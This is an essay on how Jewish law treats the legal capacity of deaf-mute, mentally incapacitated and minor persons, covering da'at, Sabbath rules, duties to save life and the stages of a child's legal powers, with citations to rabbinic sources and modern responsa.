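# Deaf, Mentally Incapacitated and Minor Persons in Jewish Law: Degrees of Legal Capacity and the Question of Artificial Minds

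## The three classes and what they lack

Jewish law, or halakha, has three classes of people who lack the legal capacity of an ordinary adult. The *cheresh* is a deaf person who does not speak, the *shoteh* is a person whose mind is too disordered for legal acts, and the *katan* is a minor. Rabbinic texts list them together so often that *cheresh, shoteh ve-katan* is almost a single term. According to the rabbis, all three lack *da'at*, the understanding and settled intention that a legal act requires. Most legal systems restrict the legal capacity of minors and people with severe mental illness, but including the cheresh is more unusual, and rabbis have argued for centuries about which deaf people belong in the group.

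Halakha grew in layers, and all of them bear on these classes. The oldest rabbinic layer is the Mishnah, a collection of rulings and disputes in 63 tractates. *What the Rabbis Heard* (Gracer, 2003) dates the rabbis quoted in the Mishnah to between about 50 BCE and 200 CE. The Tosefta preserves sayings from the same period that the Mishnah's editors left out. The Babylonian Talmud records later generations' line-by-line arguments over the Mishnah, often without a verdict. Medieval scholars then wrote codes that did give verdicts. One of the most systematic is the *Mishneh Torah*, written in Egypt in the 1170s by Moses Maimonides (1135–1204), known by the Hebrew acronym Rambam. Joseph Caro's sixteenth-century *Shulhan Arukh* became the standard reference. Rabbis also wrote responsa, which are answers to particular questions.

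Rabbis distinguish Torah law, which they hold comes from Scripture, from rabbinic law, which their predecessors enacted and which is weaker and more flexible. A cheresh may lack a legal power under Torah law but have a limited form of it under rabbinic law.

### Who counts as a cheresh

The basic definition of the cheresh comes from a passage on *terumah*, the share of a harvest that the owner must set aside for the priests before anyone eats from it. *Mishnah Terumot*, in the online library Sefaria, lists five kinds of people who may not separate terumah and whose act is void if they try: the cheresh, the shoteh, the minor, anyone who separates it from produce that is not his own, and a non-Jew who separates it from a Jew's produce, even with permission. A deaf person who can speak should not separate terumah either, but if he does, it is valid. The cheresh of whom the sages generally speak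 "is one who neither hears nor speaks".

A deaf person who can speak should not separate terumah because he ought to hear himself recite the blessing, according to Obadiah of Bartenura, whose commentary accompanies the text in *Mishnayos Terumos Perek 1 Mishnah 2*. If he does separate it, the separation is still valid, since the fault is in the blessing and not in the separation itself. A separation made by a cheresh has no legal effect.

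The opening mishnah of Tractate Hagigah requires everyone to appear at the Temple on the three pilgrimage festivals, with exceptions that begin with the cheresh, the shoteh and the minor and also include women, slaves, the lame, the blind, the sick and the old. In the passage translated in Hadran's *Chagigah 2*, the rabbis reasoned from this grouping. Because the shoteh and the minor lack da'at, the cheresh listed with them must lack it too, and must therefore be the person defined in the mishnah in Terumot, who neither hears nor speaks. Someone who speaks but does not hear, or who hears but does not speak, is competent and owes the commandments like anyone else.

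The rabbis knew of a contrary tradition that exempted a person who lacks only hearing or only speech. Ravina (or, in another version, Rava) reconciled the two by adding words he thought were missing. Such a person is exempt from appearing at the Temple but must still fulfill the festival's other duty, rejoicing, which meant eating the sacrificial meat. The cheresh, the shoteh and the minor are exempt even from rejoicing, because they are exempt from every commandment in the Torah.

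The definition has exceptions. Bartenura denied that it is a general rule, since the mishnah in Hagigah exempts a deaf person who can speak. Maimonides made another exception for commerce in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sales*. He grouped the deaf person who speaks with the cheresh, so both may sell movable goods but not land. A mute person who hears may sell movable goods or land if he passes a test of understanding or writes his instructions by hand.

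Rashi, the eleventh-century French commentator, wrote that the rabbis took it "as established fact" that a person who neither hears nor speaks lacks understanding. The translation is from *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person who Cannot Speak*, by the Orthodox rabbinical school Yeshivat Chovevei Torah. Rashi added that a deaf person who does speak must have heard normally until he learned to talk. Maimonides explained in his commentary on Terumot that a child born deaf never learns to speak because he never hears others speak. Since the deafness causes the muteness, the sages could use the one word cheresh for both.

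Maimonides was largely right about the mechanism, which makes the classification harder to defend. If a deaf child is silent because he has never heard speech, his silence is evidence about his hearing, and drawing a conclusion about his mind takes a further step. Rashi took that step by appealing to what the rabbis had established, but he didn't say how they had established it. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah asks whether he meant an assessment or a tradition. The difference matters because an assessment is far easier to overturn with new facts than a tradition is.

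Barmash (2011), in *The Status of the Heresh and of Sign Language*, a responsum for the law committee of Conservative Judaism, argues that the rabbis ruled as they did because they were bewildered and could not determine what went on in the mind of a cheresh. A few sages doubted or rejected the classification from the start, which gives this argument some support. Gracer concludes that the rabbis took the surrounding culture's beliefs about deafness into Jewish law. Aristotle, for example, held that hearing "contributes most to the growth of intelligence" and that people blind from birth are more intelligent than people born deaf and mute. The rabbis' view does resemble his, but the case for borrowing rests on the fact that Jews lived among Greeks and Romans. People who knew nothing of Aristotle could have made the same mistake about a neighbour who did not talk.

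A katan is generally a boy under 13 or a girl under 12. Maimonides defined the shoteh to include anyone whose mind is constantly confused about even one subject, however sensibly the person talks about others, and not only people who walk about naked, break things and throw stones. Which signs a court should require became a matter of fierce dispute.

### Two awkward words

The opposite of a cheresh or a shoteh is a *pikeach*, a person of full legal capacity. In a passage translated in *Din & Daf* (Stein Hain, 2024), Maimonides reserved the word for men and women of completely sound mind who are neither cheresh nor shoteh. But pikeach can also simply mean "hearing". In a note, *Marriage in Sign Language* (Lau, 2014), a responsum by an Israeli Orthodox rabbi, traces both senses to a root that means "open". The Bible uses the root mostly for eyes and once for ears, and halakhic writing does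 not clearly separate "hearing" from "intelligent".

Translators differ on the word in the Hagigah passage, which concludes that a deaf person who speaks and a mute person who hears are both like *pikchin* (the plural) in all respects. Hadran translates it as those who "can see and hear", Yeshivat Chovevei Torah as "sensible", and Barmash as "of sound mind". Only a translation about competence makes sense there, since one of the two people is deaf.

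Cheresh is usually translated as "deaf-mute". Barmash accepts this as a description of what the historical sources mean but notes that it can offend today. It can also mislead, because it suggests that deaf people who do not speak have something wrong with their voices, which is rarely the case. For these reasons the English term now belongs only to historical texts. Barmash also quotes the rabbi David Feldman, who wanted to abolish the Hebrew word *heresh* from modern vocabulary and coin a new one, so that living deaf people would no longer be linked to the old category.

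### What a person without da'at cannot do

Gracer glosses da'at as "knowledge, intelligence, morality, reasoning abilities", but in legal use it has a narrower meaning. A person has da'at for an act when he knows what the act is and means to do it. In terumah, for example, the owner's intention when separating the grain makes one heap sacred and the rest ordinary food. A cheresh, a shoteh or a minor can move the grain, but the rabbis hold that they lack the intention. For the same reason, as Gracer reports from tractate Arakhin, none of the three can vow another person's worth to the Temple.

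Divorce law shows how will affects legal capacity. According to the mishnah, in Sefaria's translation, a man who becomes a cheresh after his wedding may never divorce his wife, but a husband may divorce a wife who becomes deaf in the same way. Rabbi Yohanan ben Nuri asked why the two cases differ. His colleagues answered that a woman can be divorced with or without her consent, but a man divorces only by his own will. A person whose will is not required for a transaction therefore does not need da'at for it.

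The widest loss is exemption from the mitzvot. An early rabbinic commentary on Exodus, quoted by Lau, bases the Sabbath exemption on the verse that gives the day's purpose, "that you may know that I am the Lord who sanctifies you". The rabbis reasoned that a duty whose purpose is knowledge falls only on people capable of knowing. Exemption is a loss because in halakha obligation is the mark of full standing. Someone exempt from a commandment cannot perform it on behalf of others, so a cheresh cannot blow the ram's horn for a congregation at the New Year. Nor does a cheresh count towards the *minyan*, the quorum of ten for communal prayer.

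The three classes also cannot testify. In *Edut Chapter 9*, the chapter of his code on who may not be a witness, Maimonides disqualified the shoteh because he is not bound by the commandments, and the cheresh because he is of unsound mind and likewise not bound by them. Minors are disqualified because Deuteronomy uses the word "men" for those who stand before the court.

Sales by any of the three are void under Torah law, but the rabbis let the cheresh and the minor trade in movable goods so that they could make a living, and had the court appoint a guardian for the shoteh. All three also lack agency, the power to act in law for someone else or to appoint another to act. A man can acquire goods merely because they lie in his courtyard, since the courtyard counts as his agent. Maimonides therefore concluded that a boy cannot acquire goods this way, though a girl can, because the rabbis treated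 her courtyard as an extension of her hand.

Marriage belongs on the same list because it begins with an act of acquisition. The man gives the woman a ring and declares her consecrated to him, which Lau explains requires full powers of reason. The rabbis created a weaker form of marriage for the cheresh, which binds only under rabbinic law. Maimonides wrote that if the wife of a cheresh accepts betrothal from a hearing man, the second betrothal takes effect, which could not happen if her marriage were valid under Torah law.

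A lack of da'at also protects a person from liability for injuries. Gracer cites a mishnah that calls it "a bad thing" to collide with any of the three, because whoever injures them must pay, while they owe nothing for the injuries they cause. The same rule applies to their oxen. If a competent owner's ox gores the ox of a cheresh, the owner is liable, but a cheresh whose ox gores a competent owner's ox is not.

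A blind man loses far less under Jewish law than a cheresh does. He may not chant from the Torah for the congregation, Barmash notes, because the reader must read the words from the scroll. He may not testify, even if he recognises the parties by their voices, because Leviticus describes a witness as one who has seen. He should not separate terumah, but if he does, it is valid. Each restriction covers a particular act for a particular reason, and he keeps his obligations and his place in the community. Maimonides likewise granted that a deaf person who speaks and a mute person who hears are of sound mind, but barred them from testifying because a witness must hear the judges' warning and answer aloud. The cheresh, by contrast, is exempt from all the commandments. Barmash observes that no other physical disability brought this exemption, because the rabbis linked no other to the mind.

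### Outward marks or actual understanding

A court can apply a requirement of da'at in two ways, which Yeshivat Chovevei Torah calls formalist and realist. Under the formalist approach, the court looks at outward marks, such as age or hearing and speech, regardless of the individual's intelligence. Under the realist approach, it asks whether the person actually understands. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah holds that halakha generally takes the formalist approach, because fixed classes spare judges a fresh assessment in every case.

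The rule has large exceptions. Maimonides set a purely formal age limit for testimony, barring even a wise and understanding boy until he comes of age. But he had courts test children who trade in movable goods, since one child understands business at seven and another does not at thirteen. A court has little choice but to judge whether someone is a shoteh on the facts, and Maimonides left that decision to the judge, reasoning that nobody can set down people's states of mind in a book.

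The legal status of the cheresh depends almost entirely on which approach governs. The Talmud records a ruling by Rav Kahana that if a cheresh can express himself in writing, others may write a *get*, a bill of divorce, on his instructions and give it to his wife. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah explains that this may be because writing proves he has a mind, or because it counts as a kind of speech. Either reason would take almost every deaf adult today out of the class. But the Talmud ultimately treats Rav Kahana's ruling as a minority view, and Maimonides accordingly ruled that a husband who has become a cheresh cannot divorce by gesture or in writing, "even though his mind is fine and clear".

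That ruling is hard to reconcile with Rashi's explanation. If the cheresh has no standing because the rabbis found that he has no understanding, then a cheresh with a clear mind ought to have standing. A defender can reply that the rabbis legislated for the class, and that a few remarkable individuals do not change the rule. This reply works only if such individuals are exceptions. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah argues that once intelligence turns out to be the norm among deaf people, there is "a compelling reason (and moral imperative)" to look for a halakhic way to redefine the class.

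## Who should carry a traveller's purse on the Sabbath

The rabbis had to choose between the cheresh, the shoteh and the minor in the case of a traveller who is still on the road with money on him when the Sabbath begins at nightfall on Friday. A Jew may not carry an object four cubits (about two metres) through a public place on the Sabbath, so the traveller must find another carrier or abandon his purse.

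According to the mishnah in tractate Shabbat of the *Babylonian Talmud*, a traveller should give his purse to a non-Jew, or put it on his donkey if no non-Jew is with him. Normally a Jew may not ask a non-Jew to do forbidden work for him on the Sabbath. The rabbis made an exception because they were certain that "no man will restrain himself where his money is concerned", and that a traveller with no lawful way to save his purse would carry it himself. Rava limited the exception to the traveller's own purse, so it does not cover anything he finds along the way.

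The non-Jew comes before the donkey because the Ten Commandments require a man to let his animals rest, and he has no such duty towards a non-Jew. Shneur Zalman of Liadi, the founder of Chabad Hasidism, gave the same reason in his code, under *The Laws Pertaining to a Person Who Was in the Midst of a Journey*. He added that the traveller may take his purse back on Saturday night.

### The order of choice

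Later rabbis asked what the traveller should do if he has both a donkey and a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor with him. They answered that the donkey should carry the purse, because the others are human beings. This is surprising, since the traveller has a duty to rest his donkey but no duty to make the others rest. By the reasoning of the previous rule, one of them should carry the purse.

Israel Meir Kagan (1838–1933) dealt with the difficulty in the *Mishnah Berurah*, his commentary on the part of the *Shulhan Arukh* that covers the Sabbath. In the passage that Yeshivat Chovevei Torah translates, he agreed that the traveller need not make a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor rest. But a Jew may not feed them forbidden food, and Kagan reasoned that the traveller likewise may not make them break a Torah law by carrying his purse. If he did, he would be the one at fault, since they are exempt from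 the Sabbath.

The traveller can also use a donkey without making her carry in the full legal sense, which includes both picking an object up and putting it down. Rav Adda bar Ahava advised him to load the purse while the donkey is walking and take it off whenever she stops, so that she does neither. Someone objected that he could then do the same with a fellow Jew. Rav Pappa replied that if a man would owe a sin-offering for doing something himself, he may not do it by means of another Jew, although he would owe no offering if he did, but he may do it by means of his donkey.

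On Rav Pappa's scale, a competent companion may not carry the purse at all. Deaf, mentally incapacitated and minor companions rank between him and the donkey, since the traveller may use them, but only if he has no donkey. Joseph Caro included these rules in the *Shulhan Arukh*, along with an opinion that the traveller should load and unload these three as he would the donkey, so that they do not carry in the full sense either.

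The shoteh carries the purse if the alternative is a cheresh or a minor. Caro explained that the shoteh has no da'at at all, while the minor will have it one day.

Rabbi Eleazar would have given the purse to a minor rather than a cheresh, because he was unsure whether a cheresh lacks understanding. Most of his colleagues held that both lack it, and they saw a reason for either choice. Giving the purse to the cheresh spares the minor, who will grow up to owe the commandments and, as Sefaria's edition explains, should not get used to breaking the Sabbath. But people may mistake a cheresh for a competent adult and conclude that any adult may carry a traveller's purse, which is a reason to choose the minor. Some rabbis chose the cheresh and others the minor, and the discussion ends without a decision.

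Caro therefore let the traveller choose. The Tosafists, medieval commentators on the Talmud, had been stricter. Lau reports that they followed Rabbi Eleazar and held that the cheresh has some understanding, so the traveller may not use him to break the Sabbath.

The order seems to depend on how close each person is to being bound by the commandments. A shoteh has no da'at and nobody expects him to acquire it, so his carrying matters least. If da'at were simply present or absent, the rabbis would have had no reason to give the purse to the shoteh rather than the cheresh. Lau infers that the description of the cheresh as "not rational" was never absolute. That is a fair reading, but the distinction gave the cheresh no legal power. The same majority that spared him the purse still held his separation of terumah void.

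The argument for giving the purse to the minor is odder, because it depends on appearance rather than mental capacity. It assumes that a passer-by cannot tell a cheresh from a competent adult, which is awkward because the law groups the cheresh with the shoteh.

The rabbis also considered a traveller with no companion and no donkey. Rabbi Isaac said there was one more solution, which the sages had not wanted to reveal. The traveller could carry the purse himself in stretches of less than four cubits. The sages kept quiet about this because he might end up carrying the purse too far. They would rather have a child carry it than let a competent adult take that risk.

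Modern readers draw different lessons from the passage. Lau stresses that the three are human beings whom the traveller should not use to desecrate the Sabbath. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah cites the law as an example of exclusion, since a cheresh's exemption makes him useful to someone restricted by the Sabbath. The order of choice supports both readings, because the traveller must spare the three while he has a donkey but may use them if he has none.

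### Protection without da'at

The law of injuries protects the three much more firmly. Under *Mishnah Bava Kamma* 8:4, they can claim damages when they are hurt but never owe them for hurting others, because a person needs da'at only to owe damages.

The rules on compensation for humiliation are more complicated. The Israeli rabbi Yehuda Brandes sets them out in a chapter of *The Status of People with Disabilities in the Jewish Tradition* (Lau, 2016). According to the *Shulhan Arukh*, anyone who humiliates a cheresh must pay him. A minor receives payment if he is old enough to feel ashamed when insulted. A shoteh receives nothing because, one commentator explained, he does not notice the insult. Brandes argues that a shoteh who does notice it should be paid like anyone else. Even here the test is whether the victim can suffer the harm, and children can feel ashamed years before the law allows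 them to sell a field.

Leviticus 19:14 goes further: "You shall not insult the deaf, or place a stumbling block before the blind" (Sefaria's translation; others have "curse" for "insult"). The Hebrew word for the deaf person is *cheresh*, but the verse is older than the Mishnah's definition and may mean anyone who cannot hear. Since a deaf person will not hear the curse, the ban cannot depend on his noticing it.

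The early rabbis used the verse against cursing the deaf to show that a man may not curse his father. As Brandes recounts, they already had verses against cursing judges and rulers, but those are great men, and an ordinary father is not. The deaf person is unfortunate, but he, the judge and the ruler are all "among your people", and so is the father. On this reasoning, a person is protected because he belongs to the people, regardless of his rank or intelligence.

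Jacob Moellin, a leading German rabbi who died in 1427, applied the principle to the cheresh and the shoteh. He was asked whether a man whose son is a cheresh or a shoteh has fulfilled the commandment to have children, and he saw no reason why not. He reasoned that the son has a soul and counts as a full Israelite, that anyone who kills him is liable, and that the Torah specifically forbids cursing him.

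Brandes supports this view with a mishnah about a one-day-old baby, who can inherit property and pass it on. Whoever kills him is liable, and to his parents and relatives he is like "a full bridegroom". A newborn understands less than almost any cheresh or shoteh, so these protections cannot depend on da'at.

Joseph Babad, a nineteenth-century rabbi in Galicia, applied this one-sided duty to an old dispute about two men in a desert with enough water to save only one of them. Rabbi Akiva held that the owner of the water may keep it, because his own life comes first. Ben Petura held that they should share it, even though both would die. Babad pointed out that Ben Petura's rule assumes two people with equal duties. If one is an adult and the other a minor, the minor has no duty to save anyone and may drink all the water, while the adult must give it to the minor and die. Brandes extends the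 argument to the cheresh and the shoteh. The case is theoretical, since Rabbi Akiva's rule is the accepted one.

### Breaking the Sabbath to save a deaf person

Saving a life overrides the Sabbath. Jacob explains in *Medical frontiers in Jewish law* that the rabbis lifted the Sabbath prohibitions for any act connected with rescuing someone from mortal danger, and made such acts obligatory. One of their several reasons was that it is right to break one Sabbath for a person so that he can keep many afterwards. Someone who took that to be the only reason might doubt whether the rule covers a cheresh, who has no duty to keep the Sabbath.

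Jacob Hagiz (1620–1674) answered this question in *Halakhot Ketanot*, his collection of responsa. He came from a Moroccan rabbinic family, according to Sefaria's *Yisrael Yaakov ben Shmuel Chagiz*, and in 1658 moved from Italy to Jerusalem, where he founded the city's most influential yeshiva of the century. Yeshivat Chovevei Torah's *Halakhic Status of a Deaf Person Who Cannot Speak Intelligibly* translates much of his answer.

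Hagiz first argued that one should break the Sabbath to save even a cheresh or a shoteh, but then wrote that a plausible argument is not enough to act on in a matter of law. He could only recommend praying that no such person fell dangerously ill on the Sabbath, because everyone would be reluctant to help. In an ordinary emergency, anyone who stops to ask whether he may break the Sabbath ought to be ashamed. Hagiz thought this case was different because the patient is not obligated to keep the commandments.

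He was plainly unhappy with that position, and asked whether the cheresh belongs with the shoteh. A shoteh has no understanding, he wrote, but a cheresh lacks only hearing, and knows less than others because he cannot learn from what they say. Many deaf people, he argued, are very clever. Hagiz knew of one in his own city, a priest by descent and a leading tailor there, who was easy to teach. At prayer times the man took up a prayer book, followed the service through other people's gestures, and raised his hands with the other priests to bless the congregation. "Why should he be considered like an animal?" Hagiz asked, and he questioned whether a weak intellect could be enough to stop someone from being called a person.

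His attempts to justify the sages' view were much harsher and included a comparison with a monkey in human form. He suggested that the sages regarded anyone who lacked one of the higher senses, even a blind man, as less than a person.

Hagiz also drew his best argument for the cheresh from the comparison with blindness. A blind man cannot read the written Torah, and a cheresh cannot hear anyone teach it. But a cheresh can study in his own mind, and Hagiz held that thought counts as speech for this purpose, so a cheresh should have the same standing as a blind man, whose own obligation in the commandments was disputed. "I am afraid to say such a thing," Hagiz wrote, because the Talmud always lists the cheresh with the shoteh and the minor. He still could not see why the sages had not at least imposed the commandments on the cheresh by rabbinic law, and he left the matter for further study.

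Hagiz had the facts he needed to question the classification, but the wording of the old texts stopped him. He tried to protect the cheresh by raising his status, which does nothing for a shoteh who falls ill on the Sabbath. He would have done better to deny that a person's right to be rescued depends on his obligations.

The neighbouring responsum is even more troubling. In it, Brandes notes, Hagiz compared killing a cheresh or a shoteh to killing a person with a fatal condition, for which the killer is exempt from the death penalty. Hagiz gave little reasoning for the comparison, and many authorities, including Babad, rejected it. Brandes reports that the critics relied on Moellin's ruling that anyone who kills a cheresh or a shoteh is liable.

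In the *Biur Halakhah*, the longer notes that accompany his *Mishnah Berurah*, Kagan held that the duty to break the Sabbath to save a deaf, mentally incapacitated or minor person is obvious. He had also explained why a traveller should not make any of the three carry his purse. So in his view they are exempt from the Sabbath, but competent adults still have duties towards them.

Brandes describes it as agreed law today that saving the life of a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor overrides the Sabbath, the fast of Yom Kippur and nearly every other prohibition, as it does for anyone else. He cites Menashe Klein, a twentieth-century rabbi who worked in New York and Jerusalem, on the duty to save and treat a shoteh, even one who will remain a shoteh for life. The duty comes from the command in Leviticus not to stand by while a neighbour's blood is shed, so it applies even though such a patient will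 never be obliged to keep the Sabbath.

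## How a child gains legal powers step by step

Caro would have the shoteh, rather than the minor, carry the traveller's purse, because the minor will one day have da'at. The rabbis expected da'at to develop gradually. In the Talmud's tractate on divorce, they described a child who gains legal powers one at a time, and most toddlers can pass the test for the first.

### The pebble and the nut

Rabbi Asi described a test in which an adult hands a child a pebble and then a nut. A child who throws away the pebble and keeps the nut can tell something useful from something worthless, so Asi ruled that he can acquire property for himself, but not for anyone else. In Sefaria's translation, Asi also described a more advanced child, who takes an object and later gives it back. That child understands ownership, so Asi let him acquire property for other people too. Shmuel, a leading Babylonian rabbi,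 answered that "This and that are one". Rav Hisda took him to mean that both children can acquire property for themselves and neither can acquire it for others.

One objection in the dispute came from a mishnah about the Sabbath. Neighbours who share an alley may carry things through it on the Sabbath if they jointly own some food. One of them can set aside a barrel of wine for everyone and have a member of his household take possession of it on the neighbours' behalf. The mishnah lets him use his Hebrew maidservant, who must have been a minor because Hebrew maidservants went free at puberty. A minor therefore seems to be acquiring wine for other people. The reply was that the shared alley is a rabbinic arrangement, and the rabbis could be lenient about their own law. A second objection concerned a maidservant who redeems her master's tithe. The reply was that this case covers only produce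 that must be tithed under rabbinic law alone. On this view a child can act for others as long as nothing in Torah law depends on it.

In the passage translated in Hadran's *Gittin 65*, Rava set out three stages in a boy's legal powers and paired each with a rule for a girl of the same understanding. A boy who keeps the nut can acquire property for himself. The mother and brothers of a girl at this stage can betroth her if her father has died. The marriage is valid only under rabbinic law, and she can end it by refusing her husband while she is still a minor.

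At the second stage, from about six to eight, a boy's purchases and sales of movable goods are valid. A girl can also receive a *get* (bill of divorce), even if her father betrothed her and the betrothal therefore binds under Torah law. The third stage begins at the age of vows, when children's vows and consecrations become binding. A girl can then perform *halitza*, the ceremony that frees a childless widow from the tie to her late husband's brother. Rava added that a boy cannot sell his father's land until he is twenty.

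The boy's powers all concern property and vows, while the girl's rules all concern marriage. In the first two of the girl's rules, someone else acts first, either her family by betrothing her or her husband by divorcing her. A husband can divorce his wife without her consent, but the mishnah bars him from divorcing a girl who cannot keep her get (bill of divorce) safe, so she must know enough to look after the document.

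The rabbis had trouble saying how much that is. An early source describes a girl who guards "her bill of divorce and something else". Rabbi Yohanan thought this meant a girl who has lost her bill of divorce (*get*) and carefully guards something else that she has mistaken for it. Rav Huna bar Manoah objected that such a girl is simply a *shotah*, the feminine of *shoteh*. He preferred the explanation that she can tell her *get* from other things, which is much the same test as the pebble and the nut.

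The third pair is harder to accept as it stands. According to Hadran's *Niddah 46*, Rava held that even a girl of twelve must be physically examined for signs of puberty before halitza, yet the age of vows begins for girls at eleven. Perhaps he meant the end of the stage of vows and took the physical signs for granted.

A minor cannot appoint an agent, so even a girl who can receive her own get cannot send someone to receive it for her. If she tells a man to accept it, he only carries it to her, and her husband can change his mind until it reaches her. If her father sends the man, the divorce takes effect as soon as the husband hands him the get.

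### What a seven-year-old can buy

The rule about trading comes from a mishnah that also lets a cheresh do business by gesture. The rabbis asked how old a child must be to trade. Rav Judah pointed to his son Isaac and said about six or seven. Rav Kahana said seven or eight, and an older tradition said nine or ten. According to *Gittin*, the three answers do not conflict, because each child "varies according to his intelligence".

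Rabbi Abba bar Jacob reported in Rabbi Yohanan's name that young children's purchases are valid because children need ordinary necessities. An orphan has to eat, and shopkeepers will not sell to someone whose purchases are void. The rule therefore does not depend on seven-year-olds possessing da'at. A child's sharpness determines when he can use the concession safely.

In a passage collected in Sefaria's *Intent of the Seller and the Purchaser*, Rafram said that children's trades are valid only if no guardian manages their affairs. This limit makes sense because a child with a guardian has someone to shop for him.

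A child who pays the wrong price has the same protection as an adult. Maimonides explained in *Mishneh Torah, Sales 29:6* (Sefaria) that if the error is less than a sixth of the object's value, the child has waived the difference. If it is exactly a sixth, the other party must return the excess, and if it is larger, the deal is void.

Gifts were more difficult, since a child does not need to give things away to earn a living. Rav Yemar held that a young child's gift is void, and Mar, the son of Rav Ashi, held that it is valid. When members of the academy reported the dispute to Rav Mordecai, they reversed the names. He corrected them, explaining that he had once asked Rav Ashi himself, who said that the gift is valid, whether it is large or small and whether the child is ill or well.

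A rule about the festival of Sukkot seems to contradict him. On the first day, a man must own the *lulav* (palm branch) he waves. The Talmud, in Sefaria's translation, warns him not to give his lulav to a child before using it himself, because a child can acquire things but cannot give them away. A commentary printed with the passage explains that the child lacks da'at. The two rulings can be reconciled if the child's gift is valid only in rabbinic law. Such a gift can transfer a toy, but a lulav given back this way may not count as the man's own for a Torah commandment.

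Later authorities asked the same question about acquisition. The mishnah calls taking what a cheresh, a shoteh or a minor has found "a kind of robbery", which the rabbis forbade to keep the peace, though Rabbi Jose called it actual robbery. According to Dafyomi.co.il's summary, the *Magid Mishneh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code, infers that a minor acquires nothing under Torah law. It also records the view that he does if a competent person transfers the object to him, because the giver's da'at makes up for the child's lack of it. On that view, a child would have a stronger title to a nut he is given than to one he finds. Related rules distinguish between a child's deeds, which can have legal effect, and his unspoken thoughts.

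The codes disagree about the age at which a child no longer has to pass the test of sharpness. According to Daf Notes (2010), Asher ben Yehiel (the Rosh), a leading medieval authority, required it only up to the age of ten. Maimonides read the ages in the Talmud as examples and kept the test until thirteen. Caro followed Maimonides, and Moses Isserles, who added the customs of northern European Jews to Caro's code, recorded the Rosh's view.

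These rules still govern children's swaps. In a dialogue in The Jewish Press, a rabbi tells a boy that his father can annul his sale. The rabbi says a child with some sense of business can sell from the age of six or seven, and presumes that almost every child has that sense by ten. Fried explains that Maimonides and Caro softened Rafram's rule, so that a child with a guardian may trade unless the guardian objects. A father who dislikes a swap can therefore call the other boy's parents and undo it. If the toy has been broken in the meantime, the loss is one that parents accept whenever they give things to young children.

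### The year of examined vows

A vow can forbid something to the person who makes it or dedicate property to the Temple. Deaf, mentally incapacitated and minor persons cannot make vows, but the Talmud makes an exception for a minor in the last year before adulthood. According to the mishnah quoted by Sefaria, other people can vow the worth of a person in any of these three classes to the Temple.

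Adults examine a child's vows for one year. For a girl that year starts at eleven years and one day, and for a boy it starts a year later. Each time, they ask whether the child understands the vow and knows in whose name he or she made it. If so, the vow is binding. A vow made before that year is void, even if the child says, "We know in Whose name we vowed". A vow made after that year is binding, even if the young adult admits to not knowing this.

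Only age therefore matters before and after the year of examinations. In the discussion translated by Sefaria, the rabbis refused to lengthen or shorten that year. They asked whether adults should examine an exceptionally sharp girl a year early, and said no. They also asked whether a girl who fails for the first thirty days should have to wait until she is twelve, since thirty days can sometimes count as a year. They again said no, so the examinations continue all year.

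A clever child can trade earlier than a slow one but cannot vow earlier. The rabbis did not explain the difference. One likely reason is that trading helps a child get what he needs, while a vow only burdens him.

The rabbis also disagreed about whether girls or boys mature first. Judah the Patriarch, the editor of the Mishnah, set the earlier age for girls, and Rav Hisda found support for this in Genesis, where the verb for God's making of Eve resembles the word for understanding. Rabbi Shimon ben Elazar reversed the ages. Rav Shmuel bar Rav Yitzhak explained that a boy spends time at his teacher's house, so he becomes clever sooner. If he is right, understanding comes partly from teaching, which is similar to Hagiz's explanation of why a cheresh knows less than others.

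Rav Huna held that a child who consecrates food during the vow year and then eats it is liable to a flogging. Rabbi Yohanan and Resh Lakish would also have flogged adults who ate the food, but Rav Kahana would not. Hadran traces this dispute to whether the child's power comes from Torah law or from the rabbis, since his words can create a Torah prohibition for others only if Torah law gives him the power. Ohr Somayach's *Nidah 44-50* attributes the power to Torah law and calls the vow year a rare case in which Torah law treats a minor as an adult.

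Adulthood requires both reaching the set age and growing two pubic hairs. Rava ruled that hairs which appear before that age, even during the vow year, do not make the child an adult. Many rabbis treated hair on a nine-year-old as though it grew from a mole.

### Why land had to wait

At thirteen a boy must keep all the commandments and is liable to punishment if he breaks them, but he still cannot sell land he inherited from his father. Sefaria's *Bava Batra 155a* records that the rabbis disputed whether he must wait until eighteen or twenty. They settled on twenty. Rava held that the year must be complete, not just begun.

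Young heirs are barred from selling inherited land because young people are drawn to money, according to Sefaria's *Bava Batra 156a*. If someone jingles coins in front of an heir, he may sell everything his father left. The rule has little to do with whether he would get a fair price. One rabbi pointed out that if it did, a sale of five dinars' worth of land for six ought to be valid. A gift of land carries no such temptation. An heir gives land only to someone who has done him some good, and the rabbis upheld these gifts so that people would go on doing things for him.

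Ability mattered even here. When asked about a girl of fourteen years and one day who understood business, Rava replied that her purchases and sales were valid. This answer, in Sefaria's *Bava Batra 155b:4-6*, is hard to reconcile with a fixed age of twenty. Rava also voided a young man's sale because the seller was freeing his slaves, which Rava took as a sign of an unsound mind.

An heir's age could come into dispute after his death. In Bnei Brak, a man sold some of his father's property and died, and his relatives said he had been a minor. They asked Rabbi Akiva whether they could exhume the body and examine it. He refused because this would dishonour the dead and because the signs of puberty can change after death.

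### Ages and abilities

Stein Hain (2024), in *Din & Daf*, argues that the age of adulthood first varied with the duty and the person, and that the rabbis later standardised it at thirteen for boys and twelve for girls. The mishnah that exempts minors from appearing at the Temple, for example, gives no age. The school of Shammai exempted a child who could not ride up to the Temple Mount on his father's shoulders, while the school of Hillel exempted one who could not walk up holding his father's hand.

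The Tosefta has a list of this kind, quoted in Sefaria's *Halachot Regarding Childhood & Coming of Age*. A child who no longer depends on his mother must live in the *sukkah*, the festival booth. One who can shake a lulav must take one, and one who can wrap himself in a garment must wear fringes on it. When he can talk, his father teaches him the *Shema*, the declaration of faith in one God. When he can look after *tefillin*, the leather boxes of scriptural passages that men wear for prayer, his father gets him a pair. Shammai went further with the sukkah. When his daughter-in-law gave birth, he opened the ceiling and laid festival branches over the bed for the baby.

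Yitzhak Gilat, a professor at Bar-Ilan University, concluded from such texts that the early sages had no single age of majority. The Jerusalem Post's *Ask the Rabbi* summarises his view that young children had to keep the physical commandments and became bound by those requiring more intellect, such as vows, when they were older. Assis writes in *In a Word* that there was no bar mitzvah in Talmudic times.

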